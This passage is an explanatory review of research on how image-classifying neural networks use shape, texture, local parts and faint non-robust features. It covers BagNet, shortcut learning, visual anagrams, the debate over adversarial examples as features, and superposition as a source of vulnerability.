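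A fairer test of the earlier conclusion would apply the original shuffling and smoothing at several damage scales. Until then, the safest reading is that standard CNNs depend heavily on both fine detail and small contours, and that which of the two appears more important depends on the method. The studies agree more about newer designs. The five vision transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested kept an average of 84% of their accuracy at the typical settings for both blurring and warping, compared with 68% and 72% for the CNNs.

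### Shape information inside the network

A network that labels the image "elephant" may still encode the cat's shape. Hermann and colleagues tested this by freezing a trained network and training a simple classifier to identify the shape or the texture of a mixed image from the activity in one layer. Guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time. From the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the classifier identified the texture in 80.9% of images and the shape in 66.2%. For the 2012 CNN, it identified the shape more often than the texture, 77.9% against 65.6%. In both networks, the shape became harder to identify between this layer and the output, so the final stages discard some of the shape information.

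Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage respond to shape and how many to texture. They showed the network pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. A unit that responds similarly to both images in same-shape pairs probably carries information about shape. They estimated 349 shape units and 692 texture units after ordinary training, and 536 shape units and 477 texture units after training on restyled pictures.

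Even a network trained to classify images by shape may encode only part of an object's shape. Islam and colleagues trained a small add-on that used the activity of such a network to identify which pixels belonged to the object. For one picture that the network correctly labelled "bird", the add-on recovered only part of the bird's outline. A network can therefore have a high shape bias by relying on a few distinctive contours rather than the whole shape.

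Newer vision transformers hold much information about where an object ends. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 of them. The researchers used photographs to train a simple classifier to tell from a network's activity whether each tile of an image belonged to the object or the background. They then replaced all the textures in the test photographs with random textures or plain colours. The classifier's accuracy did not fall at all for several networks. It fell substantially for most of those trained to label ImageNet photographs, but stayed above what a tile's position alone would allow. Most of the networks also treated surrounded and bulging regions as objects, as people do, but the networks showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions.

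Identifying which tiles belong to an object is easier than recording its exact shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested the lists of numbers that CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, use to summarise an image. The researchers trained a separate network to extract everything these lists contained about shape, and concluded that the lists lacked some of the shape information.

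Vision-language models typically join an image network to a language model, which produces the answer. The language model can also fail to use information that the image network passes on. In the 2024 study, Gavrikov and colleagues found evidence that the image network passed on both shape and texture, but the language model put almost all its confidence in one of them. In one model, the shape and texture answers were the top two for only 17.7% of the mixed images.

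Other information hardly reaches the language model in a usable form. In the 2026 study, when instructed to attend to coarse content or to fine detail, the four models chose that cue at most 68% of the time. Simple classifiers could only weakly detect several of the cues that resisted instructions in the image network's output. The researchers then left the models' weights unchanged and trained a few extra inputs to the image network. With these inputs, the models followed the chosen kind of detail, or the chosen picture of two overlapping ones, 87% to 99% of the time. The image network could therefore extract the information, but did not normally make it easy for the language model to use.

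## Recognising objects from parts without their arrangement

A network can detect an animal's ears, eyes and legs without using their relative positions. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how accurate a classifier can be without that information. They built BagNet, a CNN that scores small tiles of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so shuffling the tiles would not change its answer.

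### Adding up the evidence from small tiles

BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace many of the 3-by-3 filters. Each layer of 3-by-3 filters widens the area of the photograph that a value in the network depends on, while a 1-by-1 filter leaves that area unchanged. Brendel and Bethge used this to limit the area to tiles 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, which overlap and cover the whole photograph. For each tile, the network calculates 2,048 numbers and turns them into a score for every label. The score for the photograph is then

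score(label) = the average, over all tiles, of score(tile, label)

With 33-pixel tiles, each covering about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, BagNet had the right label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel tiles, each covering about 0.6%, it did so for 80.5%, about as many as the 2012 CNN of Krizhevsky and colleagues. BagNet's first choice was right 61.3% of the time with 33-pixel tiles, 55.1% with 17-pixel tiles and 41.4% with 9-pixel tiles, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary ResNet-50's first choice is right about 76% of the time, and its top five include the right label about 93% of the time.

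A network can therefore do well on most of the benchmark without any information about how an object's parts fit together. The gap of about 15 points in first-choice accuracy suggests that larger structures help with the rest.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could trace each label to the tiles that produced it. Much of the evidence for "tench", a large fish, came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. Lettering counted as evidence for "book jacket", even when it was on a T-shirt. BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of cucumber in it had edges like those of a green apple. A person who saw only those tiles might well choose the same label. VGG16 also got this photograph wrong.

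BagNet does not need extreme scores to work. Brendel and Bethge replaced each tile's score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original.

### Do ordinary networks add up parts too?

BagNet's accuracy shows that a network can classify ImageNet photographs from their parts without using the parts' arrangement, but not that other networks do so. BagNet can only work this way because of its design, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 can combine information from the whole photograph and might reach the same labels differently. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared how the networks behave.

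In BagNet, the effects of covering separate parts of an image add up, and one test checked whether this also holds for other networks. If covering either wheel of a bicycle lowers BagNet's "bicycle" score by 2, covering both lowers it by 4. A network that checks whether the wheels go with a frame would usually depart from this sum. The researchers covered parts of each photograph with small squares of average colour, first one at a time and then all together, when they hid a quarter of the image. They then compared the sum of the separate effects with the combined effect. In VGG16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly affected each other's contribution to the score. Such parts affected each other more in deeper and more accurate networks.

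In another test, they covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the photograph, that mattered most to the BagNet with 17-pixel tiles. Average confidence in the original label fell to 15% for VGG16 and to 37% for ResNet-152, a much deeper CNN. Covering squares chosen by the best of four standard methods for analysing the tested network itself lowered confidence less, to 16% and 48%. So the same small parts matter to all three networks. This does not show that VGG16 and ResNet-152 ignore how parts are arranged, because covering an eye would also lower the confidence of a network that checks where the eye is.

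Brendel and Bethge also gave VGG16 scrambled photographs that kept the statistics of local features but not their positions. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures much harder to recognise. The method for making the pictures matches the internal activity of a VGG network, which gives VGG16 an advantage. It does not work for ResNet and DenseNet. Together, the tests make a good case that VGG16 works much like BagNet and a weaker one for deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge conclude only that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part".

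### Shortcut learning

Fingers help a network identify a tench in a fisherman's photograph, but not a tench in a lake. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls reliance on this kind of cue a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test pictures but fails when conditions change.

Researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would separate them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures of the same kind, so an ordinary test cannot show which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other places. People usually go by shape, but nothing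 in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule. The shortcuts a network can learn depend partly on its design. A CNN, for example, could not have learned this one.

The training loss explains why shortcuts are common. Suppose half of the training photographs show cows and half show camels, and 98% of the cows but only 2% of the camels are on grass. A network that gives each label a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only to detect grass and gives the more likely label 98%, the loss falls to about 0.10. After that, only the few cows off grass and camels on grass still push the weights strongly towards features of the animals.

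Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because cows spend most of their time on grass. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large collections contain many such regularities. Some are easy to notice, but others are fine patterns that people can hardly see, such as the non-robust features discussed in the next section.

Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

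### Animals in unfamiliar places

The usual example of a shortcut is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave three photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and the labels for the seaside picture were correct, although they left out the cow.

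Beery and colleagues measured the problem using images from camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. They used 20 cameras in the American Southwest and 15 categories of animal. They trained a CNN on 13,553 images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on images taken by the same cameras on other days and by nine new cameras.

| Images | Error rate at familiar cameras | Error rate at new cameras |
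|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and each location had its own mix of species. The background therefore helps to predict the animal at a familiar camera, but these associations are useless or misleading at a new one. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so it probably does not explain the difference.

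Cropping the images to the animal halved the difference in error rate between familiar and new cameras, from about 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras. A rectangular crop leaves some background around the animal, and cameras also differ in lighting, flash and distance. The experiment therefore shows that the network depended on familiar conditions, of which the background was only one. Camera-trap researchers still face this problem, which *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) calls a "persistent difficulty".

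Newer networks trained on far more varied pictures also do worse in unusual settings. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in typical surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP networks were significantly less accurate on the photographs with unusual surroundings. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that misleading backgrounds cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. Photographs taken in unusual places may also be harder for other reasons.

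People also use an object's surroundings. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster where they expect to see them, but removing the surroundings affects people's answers much less than a network's.

### Sixteen tiles that form two animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which only the arrangement of the parts changes. They made pairs of pictures, called visual anagrams, in which both pictures use the same 16 square tiles. In one pair, the tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

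They made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step to fit a text description. At each step, the generator estimated what noise to remove from the tiles in wolf order to get a wolf, and from the same tiles in elephant order to get an elephant. The program rearranged the second estimate into wolf order, combined it with the first and updated the picture. After many steps, the tiles formed a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The researchers made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal, all in the style of black paint on a grey background.

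Their measure, the configural shape score, counts only complete pairs:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures labelled correctly ÷ all pairs

With nine possible answers, random guessing gets both pictures right in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of pairs, or about 1.2%. Counting pairs matters because a network that ignored arrangement entirely would give both pictures the same label, so it could get half of all the pictures right without getting both right in any pair.

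Doshi and colleagues also tested people in a small laboratory experiment. Each picture appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and participants chose one of nine icons. The researchers plot the human score as a line without stating the number, and treat it as an approximate baseline. The best of the 86 networks they tested came close to the human score.

Moving the tiles creates new contours where they meet, so a network could pass the test using only features at these borders. BagNet's own small tiles can straddle the borders, but the three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, or at most four of the 72 pairs, so very local contours are not enough. However, the anagram tiles are 64 pixels wide, so a network might still recognise a head formed by two neighbouring tiles without using the rest of the animal.

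### Similar accuracy, different scores

Two vision transformers of the same basic design, ViT-B/16, show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model uses the arrangement of parts. One learned from labelled photographs, and the other, SigLIP, learned to match images with text.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
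| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96% | 77.78% |

SigLIP got both pictures right in 56 of the 72 pairs, the other network in 17, and ResNet-50 in 12. Because 72 is a small number of pairs, Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440. The 86 networks' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99.

A high score is more informative than a low one, because a network must respond to some difference in arrangement to get both pictures right but can fail for other reasons, such as the unfamiliar painted style. A network that used arrangement perfectly but mislabelled a random half of the pictures because of their style would label both pictures correctly in only about a quarter of the pairs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks could label single anagram pictures. That makes style less likely to explain the whole gap, but a network that ignores arrangement could also label one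 picture in each pair.

The networks' internal activity gives more direct evidence. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring network trained on images and text, pictures made from the same tiles produced the most similar activity. By the last layers, two wolves made from different tiles produced more similar activity than a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles, and sharing tiles no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, sharing tiles had a larger effect than showing the same kind of object, right through to the last layer.

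### Blocking comparisons between distant tiles

Researchers can test the role of distance between tiles in a vision transformer by blocking some of the comparisons that attention makes between them. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2, which scored 61.11% on the anagrams. DINOv2 cuts each picture into a 16-by-16 grid of its own tiles, each 14 pixels wide.

They restricted one layer at a time so that each of these tiles could exchange information only with tiles one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply lowered the configural shape score and changed the summary that the network uses to choose a label. Allowing only comparisons with tiles further away changed little or nothing. Blocking the distant comparisons had less effect in the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, which already had a low score.

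The researchers conclude that the score requires comparisons between tiles more than two apart, and that these comparisons are enough to produce it. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second goes too far, because the other layers could still compare neighbouring tiles. A comparison counts as "distant" here if it spans more than about 28 pixels, which is less than half the width of one anagram tile. The test shows that DINOv2 combines information over longer distances than BagNet's smaller tiles allow, but not that it compares the two ends of the animal.

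How a network represents position also matters. The ViT-B/16 that scored 23.61% adds a learned code for each tile's absolute position. Versions that represent the tiles' relative positions scored between 38.89% and 52.77%, although they too learned from labels. In the follow-up *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that high-scoring networks preserve the spatial relations between tiles into their deeper layers, while the information about each tile's content comes to reflect its surroundings.

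### Higher shape bias without better use of arrangement

Doshi and colleagues found that training on restyled photographs, which raises shape bias, had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Networks given adversarial training against stronger attacks had a higher shape bias but were no better at the anagrams.

A network's shape bias can rise because it uses shape better or because it uses texture less. For a ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures, maps of the pixels that affected its answers often highlighted small fragments instead of the whole object. Across the 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so either one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

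The configural shape score was also better than shape bias at predicting how much a network relies on the object rather than the background, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.32. This might mean that using the arrangement of parts makes a network less likely to rely on the background. But the networks with high scores also tend to be newer and to have learned from more data, which could independently increase both the score and the reliance on the object.

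### Do networks in general ignore the whole object?

Only some neural networks recognise objects from their parts with little or no use of the arrangement. BagNet ignores arrangement by design, VGG16 largely ignores it, and ResNet-50 seems to make only limited use of it, since it gets both pictures right in just 12 of 72 pairs. But several vision transformers, including SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2, get both right in most pairs, which they could not do from a list of parts.

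People can also recognise objects from parts without their arrangement. In the shuffling experiment of Burgert and colleagues, people kept most of their accuracy even with the smallest tiles. Unlike BagNet, people can use the arrangement when the parts alone are not enough to identify the object.

Doshi and colleagues think the training goal explains much of the difference between networks. DINOv2 learns by making its output for a small crop of a photograph match its output for a larger view, which rewards it for relating parts to the whole. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learn to match an image to a description of its overall content. ImageNet training requires only the right label, and BagNet's accuracy shows that local parts are often enough to find it.

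*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) also found that the training goal matters more than the choice between a CNN and a vision transformer. CNNs that learned to fill in hidden parts of images were sensitive to global structure, and further training on labels weakened this sensitivity. Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, found that learning to fill in missing pixels was not enough for a high score on the anagrams. The two studies used different tests, so they may have measured different abilities, but both suggest that ordinary training on labels does little to make a network use the whole object.

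## Networks that learn from mislabelled images: where the misleading features come from

Photographs may contain patterns that predict the label but, unlike the grass behind a cow, are too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes networks rely on such patterns, and that attackers change the label a network gives by altering them. To test this, the researchers trained networks on photographs whose labels looked wrong to a person, and these networks then labelled many ordinary photographs correctly.

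### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. They scale each feature so that it averages 0 over all pictures and has a variance of 1. For a task with two labels, let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Then

usefulness = the average, over all pictures, of y × f(x)

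This is positive if the feature tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. An attacker who can add a perturbation δ within some limit will choose the one that makes y × f(x + δ) as low as possible, so

usefulness under attack = the average, over all pictures, of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ)

A useful feature is robust if this second number stays above zero and non-robust if it falls below zero.

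Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each picture. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. After scaling, the second is more useful (0.89 compared with 0.71) because its values for cats and dogs overlap less. If an attacker can shift either original measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of the first falls to 0.57 and that of the second to −0.89, so the second usually indicates the wrong animal.

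Ordinary training doesn't account for this difference, because using either measurement lowers the loss. If both have bell-shaped distributions and vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 for the first and 40 for the second. This classifier gets 98.7% of ordinary pictures right, but 9% of pictures attacked with a total change of 0.2.

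For a close approximation of this kind of problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training has the same effect as replacing each variance v with a larger number:

v ÷ 2 + 1 ÷ λ + √(v ÷ λ + v² ÷ 4)

Here λ (lambda) gets smaller as the attacks get stronger. If λ is 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, and the classifier correctly classifies 86% of ordinary pictures and 79% of attacked ones. It resists attacks better because it relies much less on its more useful measurement. This could also be why adversarially trained networks lose some ordinary accuracy.

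### Training on dogs labelled "cat"

Nobody can list the non-robust features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to find them:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
3. Use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network answer "cat".
4. Store the perturbed photograph with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
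5. Do the same for every training photograph, and train a new network only on the results.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, each perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 2 steps out of 255.

They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version, they assigned labels at random, so the visible animal was almost no help in predicting the label. In the other, they moved every label one place along the list, so all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog". A network could learn this second set perfectly from the visible animals, but it would then call ordinary birds "cat" and get almost every test photograph wrong.

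| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% and 11%, so the new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to identify real cats and dogs. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on a newer set of test photographs, so the result does not depend on one set.

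The version with shifted labels also shows which kind of feature the network relied on more. If it had learned from the visible animals, it would have given ordinary photographs the shifted labels. It did so for only 16.2% of them and labelled 43.7% correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also made perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. A new network trained on those images gave the shifted label to 65.5% of ordinary photographs and the correct one to 5.8%.

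### Removing the non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to make training images without non-robust features. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated training image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activity as the photograph in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the photograph's label. Since they chose the starting image at random, any feature this network did not use should have had no connection with the label.

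A new network with ordinary training on these altered images classified 85.40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 48.20% under attacks of length 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original photographs scored 95.25% and 4.49%. Changing the training images can therefore make a network more robust without changing the training method. Adversarial training on the original photographs still did better under the same attacks, at 82.48%, so the altered images provided only part of its benefit.

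### Why an attack on one network works on another

Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn some of the same faint patterns. A perturbation that adds the "cat" pattern will then push both towards "cat", even if they have different designs and starting weights. This would also explain why networks often give the same wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks of five designs on the images with shifted labels, which they had made with a ResNet-50. As the explanation predicts, the designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable, after ordinary training, to attacks made for a ResNet-50. Five designs are few, though, and some may simply be better at learning from any unusual training set.

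### Could the new network have learned something else?

The perturbations might also have strengthened features that people can see. In the version with random labels, visible features are initially unrelated to the labels, so even a tiny push towards "cat" in every image labelled "cat" creates a connection. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on these images using only ten robust features, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When trained on the images with shifted labels, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher accuracy with random labels.

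Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that this kind of result does not require the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, ran it on the training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, each paired with the network's wrong label. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes, calling a dress "8", for instance. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

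Wallace concluded that a new network can partly reconstruct an old one from its answers, a process called distillation. But in Wallace's tests, the labels carried information about the old network. For example, if the old network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network can learn the same association. The labels in the original experiment were random or followed a fixed rule, so the information about the old network had to come from the perturbations. The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had meant the distillation of features. Distilling features produces an accurate network only if those features also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

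### Perturbations that teach nothing useful

An attacker can also change a network's label without adding features that help other networks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did this by changing what the attack minimises. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into "airplane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes often appear against the sky. To avoid such changes, Nakkiran trained ten more networks and used the sum

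loss of the attacked network for the wrong label + average loss of the ten other networks for the correct label

A perturbation that adds real evidence for "airplane" would raise the second term, so the search tends to find changes that affect only the attacked network. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Measurement | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
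|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produced the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that did so on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the images: correct labels for ordinary photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the images: shifted labels for ordinary photographs | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network nearly every time, but the new network learned almost nothing about real objects from them. It learned from the visible animals instead. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network relied on the visible animals more often than on the faint patterns, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. The two experiments used different networks and perturbation limits, so how much a network relies on non-robust features seems to depend on such choices.

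A network can also become vulnerable when its training data have no non-robust features. Nakkiran generated pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds under any perturbation of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted almost all of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of only 0.01 changed this network's answer for nearly every test picture. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

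Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant only that some adversarial images come from useful features, so correcting flaws such as overfitting will not remove the whole problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images fit their explanation of transfer, since a new network could not learn from the perturbations that did not transfer. This is a good answer, but it defends a narrower claim than the one in the original paper's title.

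Nakkiran also drew a conclusion about security from the original figures. Suppose somebody perturbs every bird image in a training set towards "cat" but keeps the correct label, "bird". A network trained on these images can learn that the faint cat pattern means "bird", and may then label real cats as birds. If they do the same for every class in CIFAR-10, the network should give ordinary photographs such shifted labels 43.7% of the time, even though a person checking the training set would find nothing wrong.

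### Other kinds of training

A feature that helps a network learn from labels may be of little use in other kinds of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared training on labels with three methods that do not need them. One teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), another to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and the third to remove noise. Li and colleagues made training images by matching a network's activity, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, using an adversarially trained network for one set and an ordinary network for the other. After each kind of training, they kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its activity. Their measure was

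relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered images ÷ accuracy after training on ordinary photographs

On CIFAR-10, the lowest value across the four kinds of training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training and are not "truly useful".

This conclusion depends on Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a feature to be useful in every kind of training. The new network in the original experiment still recognised real photographs, which they do not dispute. The comparison may also put non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each altered image still looked mostly like the unrelated picture it started from, and training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern instead of the visible picture.

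Their more informative finding is that attacks transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning. So the kind of training affects transfer more than the design does, as one would expect if networks with different training goals learn to rely on different faint patterns.

Li and colleagues also found that training on robust features is not enough to make every network robust. A network trained by contrastive learning on images made with an adversarially trained network had only 0.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The training images therefore cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

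### More features than dimensions

Another explanation starts from how a network stores features. A layer's activity is a list of m numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with m dimensions. Many researchers think networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than m features if some of their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one picture, so few interfere with one another at once.

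Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show how an attacker can exploit the overlap. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the directions, each of length 1, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the strengths of the features in a picture. The network's activity h is the sum of the directions multiplied by their strengths. To read feature j, the network projects h onto vⱼ:

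vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is interference. The product vⱼ · vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is zero only when they are perpendicular.

Their simplest example is a network with seven inputs, one for each class. The correct label is the class with the largest input. The network has to compress the seven inputs into two numbers and calculate seven scores from those two. Because the correct label follows from the inputs, the researchers can tell without human judgement whether an attack has changed it. They can therefore count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

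To raise the score of a wrong class k above that of the correct class j, the best attack of a given length changes each input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where wₖ and wⱼ are the directions that the network uses to calculate the two scores. In the trained networks, these nearly matched vₖ and vⱼ.

Suppose the seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, in the order A to G, and an attacker wants to change the answer from A to B. With a total perturbation length of 0.05, the formula gives these changes:

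| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attacked input | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A still has the largest input, so it remains the correct label, but the network's score for A falls from 0.75 to 0.71 while its score for B rises from 0.71 to 0.75. Most of the attack consists of changes to C, D, F and G, which affect the choice between A and B only because their directions overlap with those of A and B. This could be why adversarial perturbations look like meaningless noise. As in the linear argument, many small changes add up, but superposition also lets us predict which changes will work.

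### Predicted attacks and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted attacks with those PGD found in networks of other sizes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perturbations at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.00. The close match is not very surprising, because these networks are linear and PGD follows their gradient, which simple algebra shows is nearly in the predicted direction.

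Their experiments on transfer are a better test. They trained seven-class networks in two dimensions from different random starting weights and varied which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% did. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to be active together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Rotating an arrangement doesn't change the best attack, because the angles between the directions stay the same.

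When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions were at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. An attacker could change the network's answer only by making another input the largest, which also changed the correct answer.

The predictions also held to some extent for vision transformers trained on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues limited the number of dimensions just before the final scores and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. One attack that changed "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the final class directions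 cannot explain them all. The network with two dimensions was also much less accurate on ordinary images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the network with ten.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in some networks that may be something other than superposition.

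### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

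In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness affects superposition, because nobody had a method for changing superposition directly. They compared ResNet-18 networks that had received adversarial training of different strengths. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks with less error, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of these directions as ordinary pictures did.

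If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues think, the error could also be smaller because the network has fewer features to store, which should make its activity easier to rebuild. Superposition would then fall because the network had lost those features, and the experiment could not show whether the lower superposition or the loss of features made the network robust.

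The two explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how far a small change in the picture can shift the feature. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on the network, because the same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to those of other features and fragile if it overlaps with them. Both explanations can account for transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs could share both the features and their arrangement.

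It is harder to explain through superposition why networks can learn from mislabelled images. In the seven-class example, slight increases in C and D are not evidence for B on ordinary inputs, so it is unclear why learning from them would help a new network recognise B. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this.

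### Real patterns or artefacts?

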